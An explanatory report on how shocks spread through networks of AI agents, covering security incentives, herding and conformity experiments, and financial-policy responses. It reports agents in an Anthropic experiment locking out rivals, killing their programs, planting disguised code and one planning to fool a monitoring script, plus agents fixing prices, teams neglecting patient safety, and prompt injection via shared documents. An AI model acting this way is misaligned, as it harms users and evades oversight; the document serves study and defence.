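At a price of 19, the firms need only an assurance that both will buy protection. If the price is 24, a firm saves money by leaving its own agent unprotected whatever the other does, so they would need a contract, a subsidy or a rule instead.

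Nagaraj and Lee's model of many firms resembles the second situation. Because they assume that risks from different sources add up, each firm's best choice doesn't depend on what the others do, and they conclude that coordination alone cannot solve the problem. In the two-firm example, the total risk is slightly less than the sum because a firm can lose its 100 only once, which is why an assurance is enough within a range of prices.

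Their model does say which firms will fall short and by how much. Suppose a compromise passes along each link with strength t, so a firm two steps away counts t² and one three steps away counts t³. Adding this up over every path to every other firm gives a firm's reach, R. The gap between the protection that is best for the group and the protection that the firm chooses for itself is

(w h / κ) × R.

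Here w is the loss from a compromise, h is the rate at which attacks arrive, and κ measures how steeply the cost of protection rises. Suppose t is 0.5 and a false message can pass from the carrier's agent to the retailer's and from there to the bank's, but never back. The carrier's reach is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, the retailer's is 0.5, and the bank's is zero. To serve the group best, the carrier should have 75 percent more protection than it would choose for itself, the retailer should have 50 percent more, and the bank should have no more than it would choose.

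When a firm chooses its protection, it considers the risk that a compromise will spread to others and return to it, but not the losses that other firms bear. In a simulated network of 200 firms averaging six outgoing links each, requiring every firm to have the protection that is best for the group reduced expected harm by 39 percent. This figure is illustrative, but it is consistent with Dziubiński and Goyal's finding that letting individual nodes choose their own defence can leave the network much worse off.

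Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2016), in *Network security and contagion*, reach a similar result for random attacks. Each agent in their model buys some probability of being immune, and an infection spreads through linked agents that are not immune. They prove that if protection is expensive enough that agents buy only small amounts, every agent buys too little. The shortfall is largest for gatekeepers, the agents through which an infection must pass to get from one part of the network to another. A gatekeeper's protection shields everyone behind it, but each agent buys protection based on its own risk, and buys less when other gatekeepers shield it.

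These results share the assumption that the rate or place of attack doesn't respond to anyone's defences. Elsewhere in the monograph, Nagaraj and Lee's attackers choose their targets, but in this theorem they strike every unprotected firm at the same fixed rate.

### When one firm's defence sends the attacker next door

If attackers look for the weakest target, a firm that protects itself may divert them to its neighbour. Acemoglu and colleagues model an attacker who sees how well everyone is protected before choosing where to strike. In one example with two linked agents, each buys a 66 percent chance of immunity, slightly more than the 63 percent that would be best for the pair. Each invests more to make the other the easier target, but they end up equally protected, so neither diverts the attacker.

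The two-agent case shows what decides the matter. Suppose both agents have a chance q of being immune, and each is the first target half the time. Agent 1 then raises its chance by one percentage point, and in response k percentage points of the attacks move to agent 2. This has two effects on agent 2:

- Half of all attacks start at agent 1, and one more in a hundred of those now stops there. This is a gain of ½.
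- The diverted attacks now start at agent 2. This makes a difference only when agent 1 would have stopped them, which has probability q, so it is a loss of kq.

Agent 1's protection therefore harms its neighbour if

kq > ½.

If attacks land at random, k is zero, so one agent's protection always helps its neighbour and the agents buy too little of it. With q at 0.63, they buy too much once k is above about 0.8. If the agents were not linked, protection would not help the neighbour, and any diversion of attacks would only harm it.

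Acemoglu and colleagues prove a more general version for networks in which every agent has the same position. In their model, the attacker needs more resources to target one agent than to spread the risk evenly. If precise targeting takes a lot of resources, the attacker behaves almost randomly and the agents underinvest in protection. If it takes few enough, they overinvest. In uneven networks, some agents protect themselves less against a strategic attacker than against random attacks, because this draws the attack to a part of the network from which it is less likely to reach them.

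Whether AI agents will have too little protection or too much therefore depends largely on how well attackers can choose their targets. An instruction hidden in a document that thousands of agents read will catch whichever agents are vulnerable. NotPetya spread similarly once inside a company. For attacks like these, the usual worry about underinvestment seems right. An attacker that uses its own agents to probe thousands of firms and then strikes the weakest is closer to the case where defenders overinvest. Nagaraj and Lee expect AI to make such reconnaissance much cheaper, which would strengthen the pressure to overinvest. They don't draw this conclusion, because their theorem on spending keeps the attack rate fixed.

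Attackers also have to know about a defence before it can divert them. If they don't know that the retailer checks new account numbers by phone, the checks won't send them to another retailer, but will still stop a false message from going further. A visible certificate of good security is more likely to move attacks elsewhere.

Firms may spend too much on security in total and still underprotect the most important component, the foundation model they share with competitors. Each firm can overinvest in monitors and filters for its own agents but can do little to protect the shared model. If this spending drives attackers away from individual agents, some may attack the shared model instead.

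### Current measurements of attack and defence

The models need numbers for the cost of attacking and the time it takes to defend. Nagaraj and Lee see tests of AI models' hacking ability as the natural source for the attack cost, but they warn that these tests are new and that the ability keeps changing.

The UK AI Security Institute's network tests of December 2026 had no active defenders. Such tests can help estimate A in the race, but not D. An equally capable defending agent might detect an intrusion and shut it down, or it might be too slow.

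Cheaper attacks would lower Nagaraj and Lee's threshold. If AI cut the cost of every attack in the earlier example by nine-tenths, breaking the shared model would cost 2 instead of 20, attacking a single agent would cost 0.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would fall from 33 agents to about 16. Most of the remaining threshold comes from the expected punishment, which does little to deter attackers who cannot be identified or don't care about being punished.

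Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 it restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

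Such a programme gives defenders a head start, L, so an attack succeeds only if A + L is less than D. If attackers need 5 days to exploit a flaw (A) and defenders need 60 days to find it, fix it and get the repair onto their customers' computers (D), a head start of 55 days is just enough to prevent the attack. Project Glasswing gave its members roughly two months before the general release, and the safeguards may have extended that. This would be enough for a company that updates its own servers every week, but perhaps not for a hospital with old equipment. Organisations outside the programme benefited only if they used software that members repaired.

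The value of the head start also depends on what the model is good at. Skill at finding flaws helps both sides, since defenders can fix what they find, but skill at exploiting flaws is more useful to attackers, especially against organisations that have been slow to install available patches.

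## When agents' reactions to each other make a shock larger

A hospital that hears of attacks on other hospitals may disconnect from its suppliers before anyone has attacked it. The suppliers then have a problem that no attacker caused. Most of the models so far leave out such reactions, because each bank or agent either fails or carries on as before. Real agents also react to one another. They may copy one another, cut one another off, mistake one another for enemies, or leave a problem for others to solve. Any of these can be sensible for one agent and still make the shock larger for the group.

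### Copying the group

Nagaraj and Lee model deference with an equation that economists use for peer effects among people. Suppose that something pushes all the agents in a fleet towards harmful behaviour, such as a false report that they all read. The harm that agent k does is

L<sub>k</sub> = u<sub>k</sub> + λ × (average harm done by the other agents).

Here u<sub>k</sub> is the harm it would do if it ignored the others, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of their average behaviour that it adds to its own. Each agent counts equally often in the others' averages, so averaging the equation over the whole fleet gives L = u + λL, or

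L = u / (1 − λ).

With λ = 0.5, deference doubles the harm. The agents respond to the push itself, then add half as much because the others have responded, then a quarter, so the total response is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 times the first. In the earlier example of a fleet with a shared fault, the expected shortfall would rise from 0.75 to 1.5 per agent.

For their reactions to make a shock larger, agents must be linked, at least in the weak sense that they can see what others do, but they don't need a shared model. Nagaraj and Lee stress that a constant λ only multiplies an existing risk. If the agents have only unrelated accidents that average 0.15, a large fleet with λ = 0.5 does harm of 0.30 per agent, which is higher but just as predictable.

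The exception is a fleet whose agents defer to each other more in bad times. Suppose deference, λ, is 0.25 normally and 0.75 in the worst 3 percent of cases, perhaps because agents under time pressure rely more on one another. The harm per agent is then 0.20 normally and 0.60 in the worst cases, and the expected shortfall is 0.44. This happens even though no two agents share a model or a fault, so using different models would not help. Nagaraj and Lee call the assumption that deference rises under stress a conjecture and say that no experiment has yet tested it.

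The amplification depends heavily on the form of the equation, in which each agent adds part of the group's behaviour to its own, as a trader might sell more because others are selling. An agent could instead compromise, giving a weight of 1 − λ to its own view and λ to the group's average. Averaging over the fleet then gives L = u, so a common push is not multiplied, and each agent's distance from the average shrinks to 1 − λ times its original size. Compromising in this way steadies a group whose errors are scattered but does not change an error that everyone shares.

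Compromise works less well when agents act one after another, because the first few have no group to correct them. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 168,480 agents running on 13 models recommended songs from a list of 48. The songs were new, and the agents saw only titles and lyrics, except in some populations where they also saw how many recommendations each song had already received.

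When agents could see the popularity counts, separate populations of the same model ended up with different favourite songs. With the songs sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later success better than the songs' appeal to agents who decided alone, for all 13 models. Popularity also differed from independent taste about four times as much as it had among people in a similar experiment when the songs were sorted, and about nine times as much when they were in random order. The comparison is rough because the people listened to real music. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were sorted.

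An experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), which Nagaraj and Lee summarise, suggests the opposite. Language models replaced financial professionals in a trading game and followed their own private information in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The results may differ from those for songs because each trader had a clue of known reliability, whereas nobody can be wrong about a song, so following the crowd carries no penalty. Agents that Hansen and Lee told to maximise profit began to follow the crowd when it was profitable, but also did so more often when it was not. The operator's instructions therefore partly determine λ, so an operator can't look up its value for a given model.

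### Giving up a correct answer

Deference is most harmful when an agent abandons a correct answer. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026) tested three models in 22,500 runs. Each model had to work out an identifier from a chain of facts buried in irrelevant text. Its instructions named other models and said they had already agreed on a different, incorrect identifier. Those other models existed only in the prompt.

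Without named peers, GPT-5.4 was right in 98 to 100 percent of runs across settings from three benchmarks. With two named peers, it was right in 43, 23 and 9 percent of runs on the three benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell less, to 59 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave in. In one setting, naming the same two peers in the opposite order raised GPT-5.4's score from 37 to 61 percent. Peers from the model's own family lowered accuracy more than a mixed group did.

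GPT-5.4's written reasoning scored much higher than its answers, and Shehata and Li conclude from this that the model often worked out the right answer and then discarded it. AlphaSignal's *How LLMs Compute the Right Answer, Then Match the Swarm’s Wrong One*, a newsletter article on the first version of the paper, points out that another language model assigned the reasoning score by rating whether the reasoning cited the relevant facts. That is weaker evidence than examining the model's internals would be. The article also describes a setting in which a single named peer cut GPT-5.4's score from 98 to 10 percent. The model copied the wrong answer in only 7 percent of those runs and ignored the puzzle in 85 percent, which means that much of the drop was not deference.

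The names themselves may matter little. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 400 questions it could clearly answer correctly, along with arguments for a wrong answer.

| What the model read before it answered | Correct answers it gave up |
|---|---|
| Three unnamed arguments for the wrong answer | 36% |
| The same, with a line saying that all three agree | 81% |
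| The same, with the names of the three models | 76% |
| The named version, presented as the model's own earlier output | 98% |
| Two named models for the wrong answer and one for the right answer | 5% |

Most of the effect came from the statement of consensus, and one dissenter removed nearly all of it. Dissent helped less when the text appeared as the model's own earlier output, and the model still gave up 24.5 percent of its answers in that case. Kumarappan and Mujoo found the same weakness in models that had not yet been trained to be helpful to users, so that training is probably not the cause.

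Models may abandon correct answers even when no peer disagrees with them. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) stated the wrong answer without attributing it to anyone, and six open models gave up 66.5 percent of their correct answers. When asked again without the wrong answer, the models gave up 10.3 percent. Some of what looks like peer pressure is therefore a response to repeated text. A false claim that appears several times in a shared document could have a similar effect on agents that never exchange messages.

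Agents can also sway each other when they run on different models. Laustsen and Popa (2026) tested seven open models in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*. Models from different families often persuaded one another, and a small model could overturn the judgement of a much larger one. Newer models are still susceptible. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested conformed when its peers' answer was close to its own, but hardly at all when the answer was far away. The paper suggests that an attacker could exploit this by moving a model through a series of small, plausible steps. It also reports that ten peers were often no more persuasive than five.

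Deferring to other agents steadies a group when those agents are right. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of DeepSeek chat agents that could read one another's messages with groups that could not. Access to messages raised the share of groups that agreed on the correct answer from 26 to 55 percent, and the share that agreed on a wrong one from 5 to 32 percent. Correct agreement rose slightly more than wrong agreement, but unanimous answers became much less reliable, falling from about 85 percent correct without messages to about 63 percent with them.

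According to *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026), measures that make a model resist wrong peers also make it less willing to accept a correction. Two tests in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) show why agents need to resist some peers and listen to others. In one, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, so the agent needed to be suspicious of its reports. In the other, four agents had to make a group decision. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only facts known to individual members pointed to the right one, so the group needed to listen to a member who knew something the others didn't.

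Anthropic's Mythos 5 was right about 85 percent of the time in both tests. In the second test, groups of the other models chose the right option in only 17 to 36 percent of runs, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Mythos 5's results suggest that a better model can reduce the conflict between suspicion and trust.

### Hoarding cash and cutting off partners

A bank that expects trouble is usually safest keeping its cash. Gai, Haldane and Kapadia (2011), in *Complexity, concentration and contagion*, modelled what happens when many banks do this. A bank that is short of cash stops renewing its loans to other banks, and some of these then run short and do the same. The shortage passes from lenders to borrowers, the reverse of how losses spread in earlier models of default. It can spread even if every loan is sound.

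A bank that holds on to its cash as a precaution can leave many other payments unmade. Suppose five banks in a ring each have to pay the next one 10 today, and only bank 1 has any cash, also 10. Bank 1 pays bank 2, which uses the money to pay bank 3, and so on until bank 5 pays bank 1, so the same 10 settles debts of 50. If bank 2 hears a rumour and keeps the money, 40 of the 50 stays unpaid, although no bank has lost anything.

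In *Cyber risk and the U.S. financial system*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) modelled a cyberattack that stops a large bank from sending payments but not from receiving them, so that it drains cash from other banks. An attack on any of the five most active US banks would affect 38 percent of the payment network on average. If the other banks responded by hoarding cash, the missed payments could exceed 2.5 times the country's daily GDP. These are model results, since no such attack has taken place.

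An agent can quarantine a partner it suspects by cutting it off, which lowers the branching ratio of a compromise. Quarantine is better than hoarding in one respect, because refusing a false message deprives nobody of anything useful, whereas a bank that hoards keeps cash that others need.

Shutdowns can spread when other agents depend on the work that stops. The retailer's agent cuts off the carrier and can no longer ship, so it cancels its orders. The supplier's agent sees a regular customer cancel everything at once, which a compromised customer might also do, so it cuts off the retailer. Shutdowns can therefore have their own branching ratio. If every agent has four partners, and each partner of an agent that shuts down has a 30 percent chance of shutting down too, the ratio is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. By the formula for outbreaks, a shutdown could then reach 31 percent of the agents even if none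 is compromised. A more suspicious rule lowers the branching ratio for compromises but raises the one for shutdowns, and an operator needs both to stay below 1.

False alarms make the shock larger. Suppose one agent in a thousand is compromised and a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the healthy ones. It will then flag about ten healthy agents for each compromised one. If every flag leads to a full disconnection, most of the disruption will come from the defence.

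These examples are invented, and there is little evidence on how real agents would behave. In the closest experiment, Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. As with hoarding, each agent's attempt to secure its own share made the shortage worse. This required only a shared resource, not a link between the agents, though running on the same model probably contributed.

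For depositors, a bank's cash is this kind of common resource. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 about AI agents and deposit runs. An agent that monitors its owner's bank around the clock could move the money within seconds of bad news, whereas many human depositors take days or do not move it at all. This delay gives the bank time to find cash, much as a trading halt gives investors time to think.

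Such a run would require only that the agents get the same news and have the same reason to hurry. They would not need to message each other or share a model. A shared model might make their timing more alike, though the identical AI investors in the European Central Bank study made different choices when the right one was unclear. Agents could also steady a bank. People often withdraw their money because they can't tell whether a rumour is true, and an agent that reads the bank's accounts and finds them sound could leave the money there. But leaving it makes sense only if the agent also expects the other depositors to stay.

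### Mistaking a colleague for a saboteur

Agents that share a workspace can also do damage by misreading each other's intentions. Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one program, which ran on a server that all three could reach. It assigned each copy a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 groups for each model it tested and watched each group for four hours.

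All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing their work. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down the others' programs, and planted harmful code disguised as another agent's. An agent based on Opus 4.6 planned to make its program report the wrong language so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

How the fights ended depended on the model. Most groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, two older models, ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. Of the groups running on Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce. In many of the peaceful endings, the agents apologised in notes attached to their code, removed what they had planted and asked for a human to decide. One agent running on Opus 4.8 admitted that it had "behaved badly with the cloaked daemon", a hidden background program. But some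 Mythos groups reached a truce only after one agent had locked out the rest and let them back in. Anthropic warns that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

The effect of the misunderstanding depends on how strongly the agents retaliate. Suppose each agent answers every act of interference with r acts of its own. One accidental overwrite then leads to 1 + r + r² + … acts in total, counting the overwrite itself. If r is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r), the same multiplier as for deference, and the exchange dies out. If r is 1 or more, the exchange continues until something else stops it. When an agent replied to an overwritten file with a script that kept killing its rival's programs, r was well above 1.

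Buterin and others hope that the threat of retaliation will keep powerful AIs at peace. That threat could not deter any agent in this case, because none of them knew that its ordinary work looked like an attack. The same response would have been right against a real intruder, and an agent that treated every intruder as a colleague would be easy to rob. Suspicion makes a system more stable when agents can check who else has legitimate work to do, but it leads to escalation when they have to guess.

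This required a link between the agents, here the shared server, and jobs that could not all succeed. It is unclear whether the agents also had to be copies of the same model, because Anthropic never mixed models. Copies may collide more often because they make the same choices. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a shared project exactly the same name. But copies might also find it easier to work out a rival's reasoning and make peace.

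A truce between agents is not necessarily good for their users. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, a commentary on the experiment, describes several runs in which Mythos 5 proposed a contest. The agents compared the speed of a version in each language and kept the winner, so two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. The agent working in Rust had already judged that Rust would win on the chosen measures. Agents can also make agreements that harm outsiders. When Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and gave them a private channel, the agents had fixed minimum prices by the third round.

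The commentary also notes that the researchers created the conflict and gave the agents full control of the server. The results therefore show how such a conflict can develop, but not how often one would arise. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but it does not describe the case.

### Leaving the check to somebody else

Besides copying, quarantine and retaliation, agents can respond to each other by doing less. Suppose a lone agent would check its work for a serious fault 90 percent of the time. In a team of eight, each agent expects another to check, and so checks only 10 percent of the time. The chance that at least one checks is 1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or 57 percent, so the team is less safe than the lone agent. Each member would have to check more than about 25 percent of the time for the team to be safer.

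*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases and kept the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95 percent of them meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

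The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams put less weight on safety. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the program caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so better models don't necessarily make worse teams. A firm can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from tests on a different task.

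Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the records of each run to find out why. Agents in teams tested the finished program for harm to patients less often. When they did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Each agent was responsible for one part of the program, and developers normally want an agent to stay within its assigned part. The researchers conclude that this diffusion of responsibility accounts for a substantial part of the gap.

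They then tried a range of remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents or the manager review each part, with or without a focus on safety | Did not reliably close the gap |
| Every programmer is told to take personal responsibility for safety | Did not reliably close the gap |
| Programmers must report safety concerns to the manager | Did not reliably close the gap |
| A group chat for the whole team | Helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview |
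| The manager writes a safety specification before dividing the work | Modest and inconsistent help |
| One programmer becomes safety lead and may change any file | Worked with three models, uneven with two |
| A safety lead and a safety specification together | Brought teams back to the level of a single agent |

The combination also worked in the worst tenth of runs, where an unaided team did the most harm. Reviewers told to consider the whole system did not close the gap, so extra checking was not enough. The safety lead was responsible for making the finished program safe and had the power to fix other agents' work. A title alone may achieve little. When Anthropic told one agent in a game-building team that it was the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it, the games were no better.

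All the teams used Claude models, and the researchers chose the sepsis task because earlier work had already found a gap there. The effect requires a shared task and an agent that knows others are working on it. It does not require much communication, since the programmers in the basic team could not message one another. There is no obvious reason it would require a shared model, though no team mixed models. Dividing the work makes a team more stable when one agent is actually responsible for the check, because the others can then concentrate on their own parts without the check being missed.

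That remedy is harder to apply between firms. The retailer's agent may pass on a changed account number because it expects the bank's agent to check the payment, while the bank's agent may let the payment through because the security company tests everyone's agents. A single operator can appoint a safety lead and let it change any file, but the five firms have no common manager, and none is likely to let another firm's agent change its files.

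## Measures to contain a shock, and how well each is supported

Each of the five firms can choose its own models, limit what its agents may do and decide whose messages to trust, but the firms can't appoint a safety lead for the whole group. Other measures, such as stopping a market or inspecting a supplier that thousands of firms share, need a public authority. Central banks and regulators discussed several of these measures in 2025 and 2026, mostly as proposals.

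### What counts as a different model

Two models from different suppliers may still fail together. Research by Zurich Insurance and the University of St. Gallen found that seemingly independent AI systems often share infrastructure, data and ways of making decisions, according to Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026).

Suppose a model is down 2 percent of the time, and the cloud service that runs it is down 1 percent of the time. A firm with one model would have no working model about 3 percent of the time. Adding a second model on the same cloud lowers this to 1.04 percent, and moving that second model to a different cloud lowers it to 0.09 percent. When both models share a cloud, the cloud causes nearly all the joint failures, so a firm that counted only its models would miss the main cause.

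Monitors that share a source have the same problem. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a fifth monitor reading the same activity log as the other four adds almost nothing, because anyone who falsifies the log deceives all five. Checking at different times doesn't fix this. If ten monitors each check once a minute, spacing the checks evenly shortens the longest unwatched gap from a minute to six seconds, but an error that all ten share still affects every check.

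Running agents on different models can also slow contagion. Suppose a compromise has a branching ratio of 1.6, so an outbreak can reach 64 percent of the agents. If half the agents, chosen at random, switch to a model on which the attack fails, each compromised agent has half as many vulnerable partners, and the ratio drops to 0.8, which is too low to sustain a large outbreak. A lie that persuades both models would spread as before, and Laustsen and Popa found that models from different families often persuade one another.

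Using a variety of models may also mean accepting a worse one. Suppose a firm's best monitor misses 1 percent of attacks, and the firm wants to add a second. A monitor from another model family misses 3 percent, and its misses have a correlation of 0.26 with the first one's. Together the two miss 0.47 percent of attacks. Adding a monitor from the same family that misses only 1 percent would lower this to 0.37 percent, despite the higher correlation of 0.36. The monitor from another family is the better choice only if it misses less than about 1.8 percent. Gorbett and colleagues measured these correlations on simple factual claims, so the break-even point for real monitors could be quite different.

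Upkeep adds to the cost of using two models, because the firm has to test each one, repeat the tests after every update, and deal with false alarms from both. A small firm might get more protection for its money from a check that doesn't involve a model, like the retailer's call to the supplier.

### Separate networks, passwords and suppliers

Dividing a fleet of agents into separate parts helps only if the parts share nothing that lets an attacker move between them. If one login service issues the passwords for every part, an attacker who takes over that service can start an outbreak in all of them at once. The best evidence for this is NotPetya, which used stolen passwords to enter machines that were otherwise protected.

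Shared suppliers can reconnect parts of a system that were separated, and these links are harder to see. DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper from Dubai's financial regulator, warns that firms with varied direct suppliers may still depend on the same infrastructure, models and identity services further up the supply chain. A firm can fairly easily find out which of its own agents share a password, but it often can't find out which cloud its supplier's supplier uses.

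Separation also matters for recovery, because a backup that shares the original's weakness will fail with it. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked whether key financial firms should have completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from "bare metal", meaning empty machines. She also asked whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, and mentioned Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022, as a model. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) describes a worst case from Britain's National Risk Register, in which an attack overwrites the data on financial institutions' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their account balances might withdraw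 their money.

The DFSA paper adds that restoring a service isn't enough if nobody can trust the identities, data and transaction records in it. If the retailer restores its agent from a backup made after the agent accepted the false account number, the next payment will also go to the attacker.

Separate passwords with narrow permissions are probably the cheapest of these measures, and they cut a link that attackers are known to use. Separate suppliers and backup systems are much more expensive, since the firm pays for capacity it seldom uses. Cutting message channels can make it harder for agents to check facts, because they also use the channels for that.

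### Stopping everything for a while

A halt gives people time to find out what is happening while the harm is still growing. Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails, "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She suggested this as a topic for research, not as a plan. She says trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but thinks that could change quickly.

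Many markets already have circuit breakers, which suspend trading in an asset when its price moves past a set limit. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) argue that AI makes these halts more important and that authorities may need to use them more widely and more often. They cite work by Guillaumie and colleagues, based on European regulatory data, as evidence that a halt can reduce volatility once it has begun.

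They also cite a drawback described by Chen and colleagues: volatility rises sharply as the price nears the limit, which makes a halt more likely. If trading stops after a 10 percent fall, an agent that wants to get out will sell at 8 percent, and another that expects this will sell at 6. Agents that all reason this way could turn a modest fall into a halt. Cecchetti and colleagues want authorities to allow for this when they set the limits, and to avoid rules that merely push trading to another country.

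A halt can also spread alarm to other markets. Investors who can't sell one asset may sell a different one to raise cash, and agents may read the halt as bad news. The DFSA paper makes a similar point about cyber defence, where steps that protect one institution can amplify a disruption when many institutions take them at once. It is unknown whether AI traders would react this way. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank told Parliament in April it was already simulating AI risks, with a focus on herding. Breeden says the Bank is working with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

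A halt also has to come in time. Nagaraj and Lee give the example of a trading agent that starts building up too large a position and will break its limit in 20 seconds. If a monitor checks the agent every Δ seconds, it needs on average

Δ × (½ + ln(1/α)/D)

seconds to detect the problem. Here α is the rate of false alarms that the firm tolerates, and D measures how much each check reveals. With their values of 0.001 and 0.2, detection takes about 35 checks. At ten checks a second that is 3.5 seconds, which leaves plenty of time to step in. At one check every 30 seconds it is more than 17 minutes. The monitor is fast enough only if it checks at least every 0.57 seconds or so. The calculation is generous to the defender, because it assumes that stepping in stops the problem completely.

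Halts therefore have reasonable support in markets, where everyone can see the price and authorities have years of experience. There is much less evidence for halting agents that run deliveries or hospitals, where no single number can trigger a halt. A halt also corrects nothing by itself. If all the traders believe the same false report, they will keep selling when the market reopens unless somebody refutes it during the pause.

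### Supervising suppliers and testing firms together

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a firm may not know what risks its AI contains. Its supplier may keep the information confidential or not know either, or the risk may arise only when parts from several suppliers work together. They conclude that regulation has to cover the whole supply chain, while the firm that uses the AI remains primarily responsible.

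Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion by considering attackers' incentives. A model becomes a more attractive target as more agents depend on it, so they argue that authorities should supervise important providers directly and that any charge for relying on a shared model should rise with the number of agents using it. The case for the second proposal is weaker if a provider's protection grows as fast as its customer base.

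Cecchetti and colleagues expect existing policy tools, once recalibrated, to be enough to keep the financial system resilient. But they also write that the concentration of AI providers and the similarity of models may require fundamental changes beyond the current rules for banks. The second view seems better for shared suppliers, because extra capital at each bank would not repair a fault in a model they all use, and the companies that develop AI are mostly outside financial supervisors' authority.

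The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act applies to critical technology suppliers, but Cecchetti and colleagues read it as covering only their cloud services and not addressing the systemic risks these suppliers create. The committee suggests that AI providers should have a financial stake in the outcome, much as a home buyer makes a down payment. This would give providers a reason to spend more on protecting their customers, who tend to buy too little protection. The proposal requires clear law on who is liable when an AI does harm, which doesn't exist yet. The committee also warns that if insurers take over the providers' share of the risk, it could build up in a few insurance companies.

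Joint stress tests check for problems that appear only when many firms are in trouble at once. Suppose five banks each plan to switch to the same backup supplier if their main one fails. Each needs 100 units of computing capacity, and the backup has 200 to spare. Each bank would pass if tested alone, but only two could switch if all five needed to at once. Breeden wants authorities to treat simultaneous disruption at several firms as more likely than before and to improve their tests for it.

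Such a test also has to use a large enough shock, because a densely linked network can withstand every shock below a certain size and still collapse under one slightly larger. Nagaraj and Lee recommend reverse stress tests, which start from a collapse and work back to what could cause it. These suit AI agents well because nobody can list all the dangerous scenarios beforehand.

The most prominent official statement is a letter that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, sent to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026. He wrote as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. According to the FSB's summary (2026), he called for the safe release of advanced models, strong recovery capabilities at financial firms, and resilience among the technology providers they share. Martin quotes him as asking firms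 to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies".

Two other documents deal with suppliers. Digital Watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance* reports that a joint statement by UK authorities in May 2026 told firms to strengthen their oversight of third parties and their ability to recover. CPMI-IOSCO's *FMIs’ reliance on third-party service providers* (2026), from two international bodies that set standards for payment systems and securities markets, discusses the suppliers that such systems depend on. Very little in these or the earlier documents is binding.

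| Measure or document | Status |
|---|---|
| Circuit breakers for ordinary trading | In force in many markets |
| The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act | In force |
| The Bank of England's cyber and operational stress test | In use |
| UK joint statement on advanced AI, May 2026 | Guidance for firms |
| Cecchetti and colleagues on wider circuit breakers and a financial stake for AI providers, December 2025 | Proposals |
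| Breeden on market-wide halts for AI trading and separate backup systems, June 2026 | Open questions |
| The FSB chair's letter, August 2026 | An appeal; the FSB is still looking at what steps it can take |
| CPMI-IOSCO on reliance on suppliers, September 2026 | Discussion paper |
| The DFSA paper, 2026 | Research, expressly not policy |

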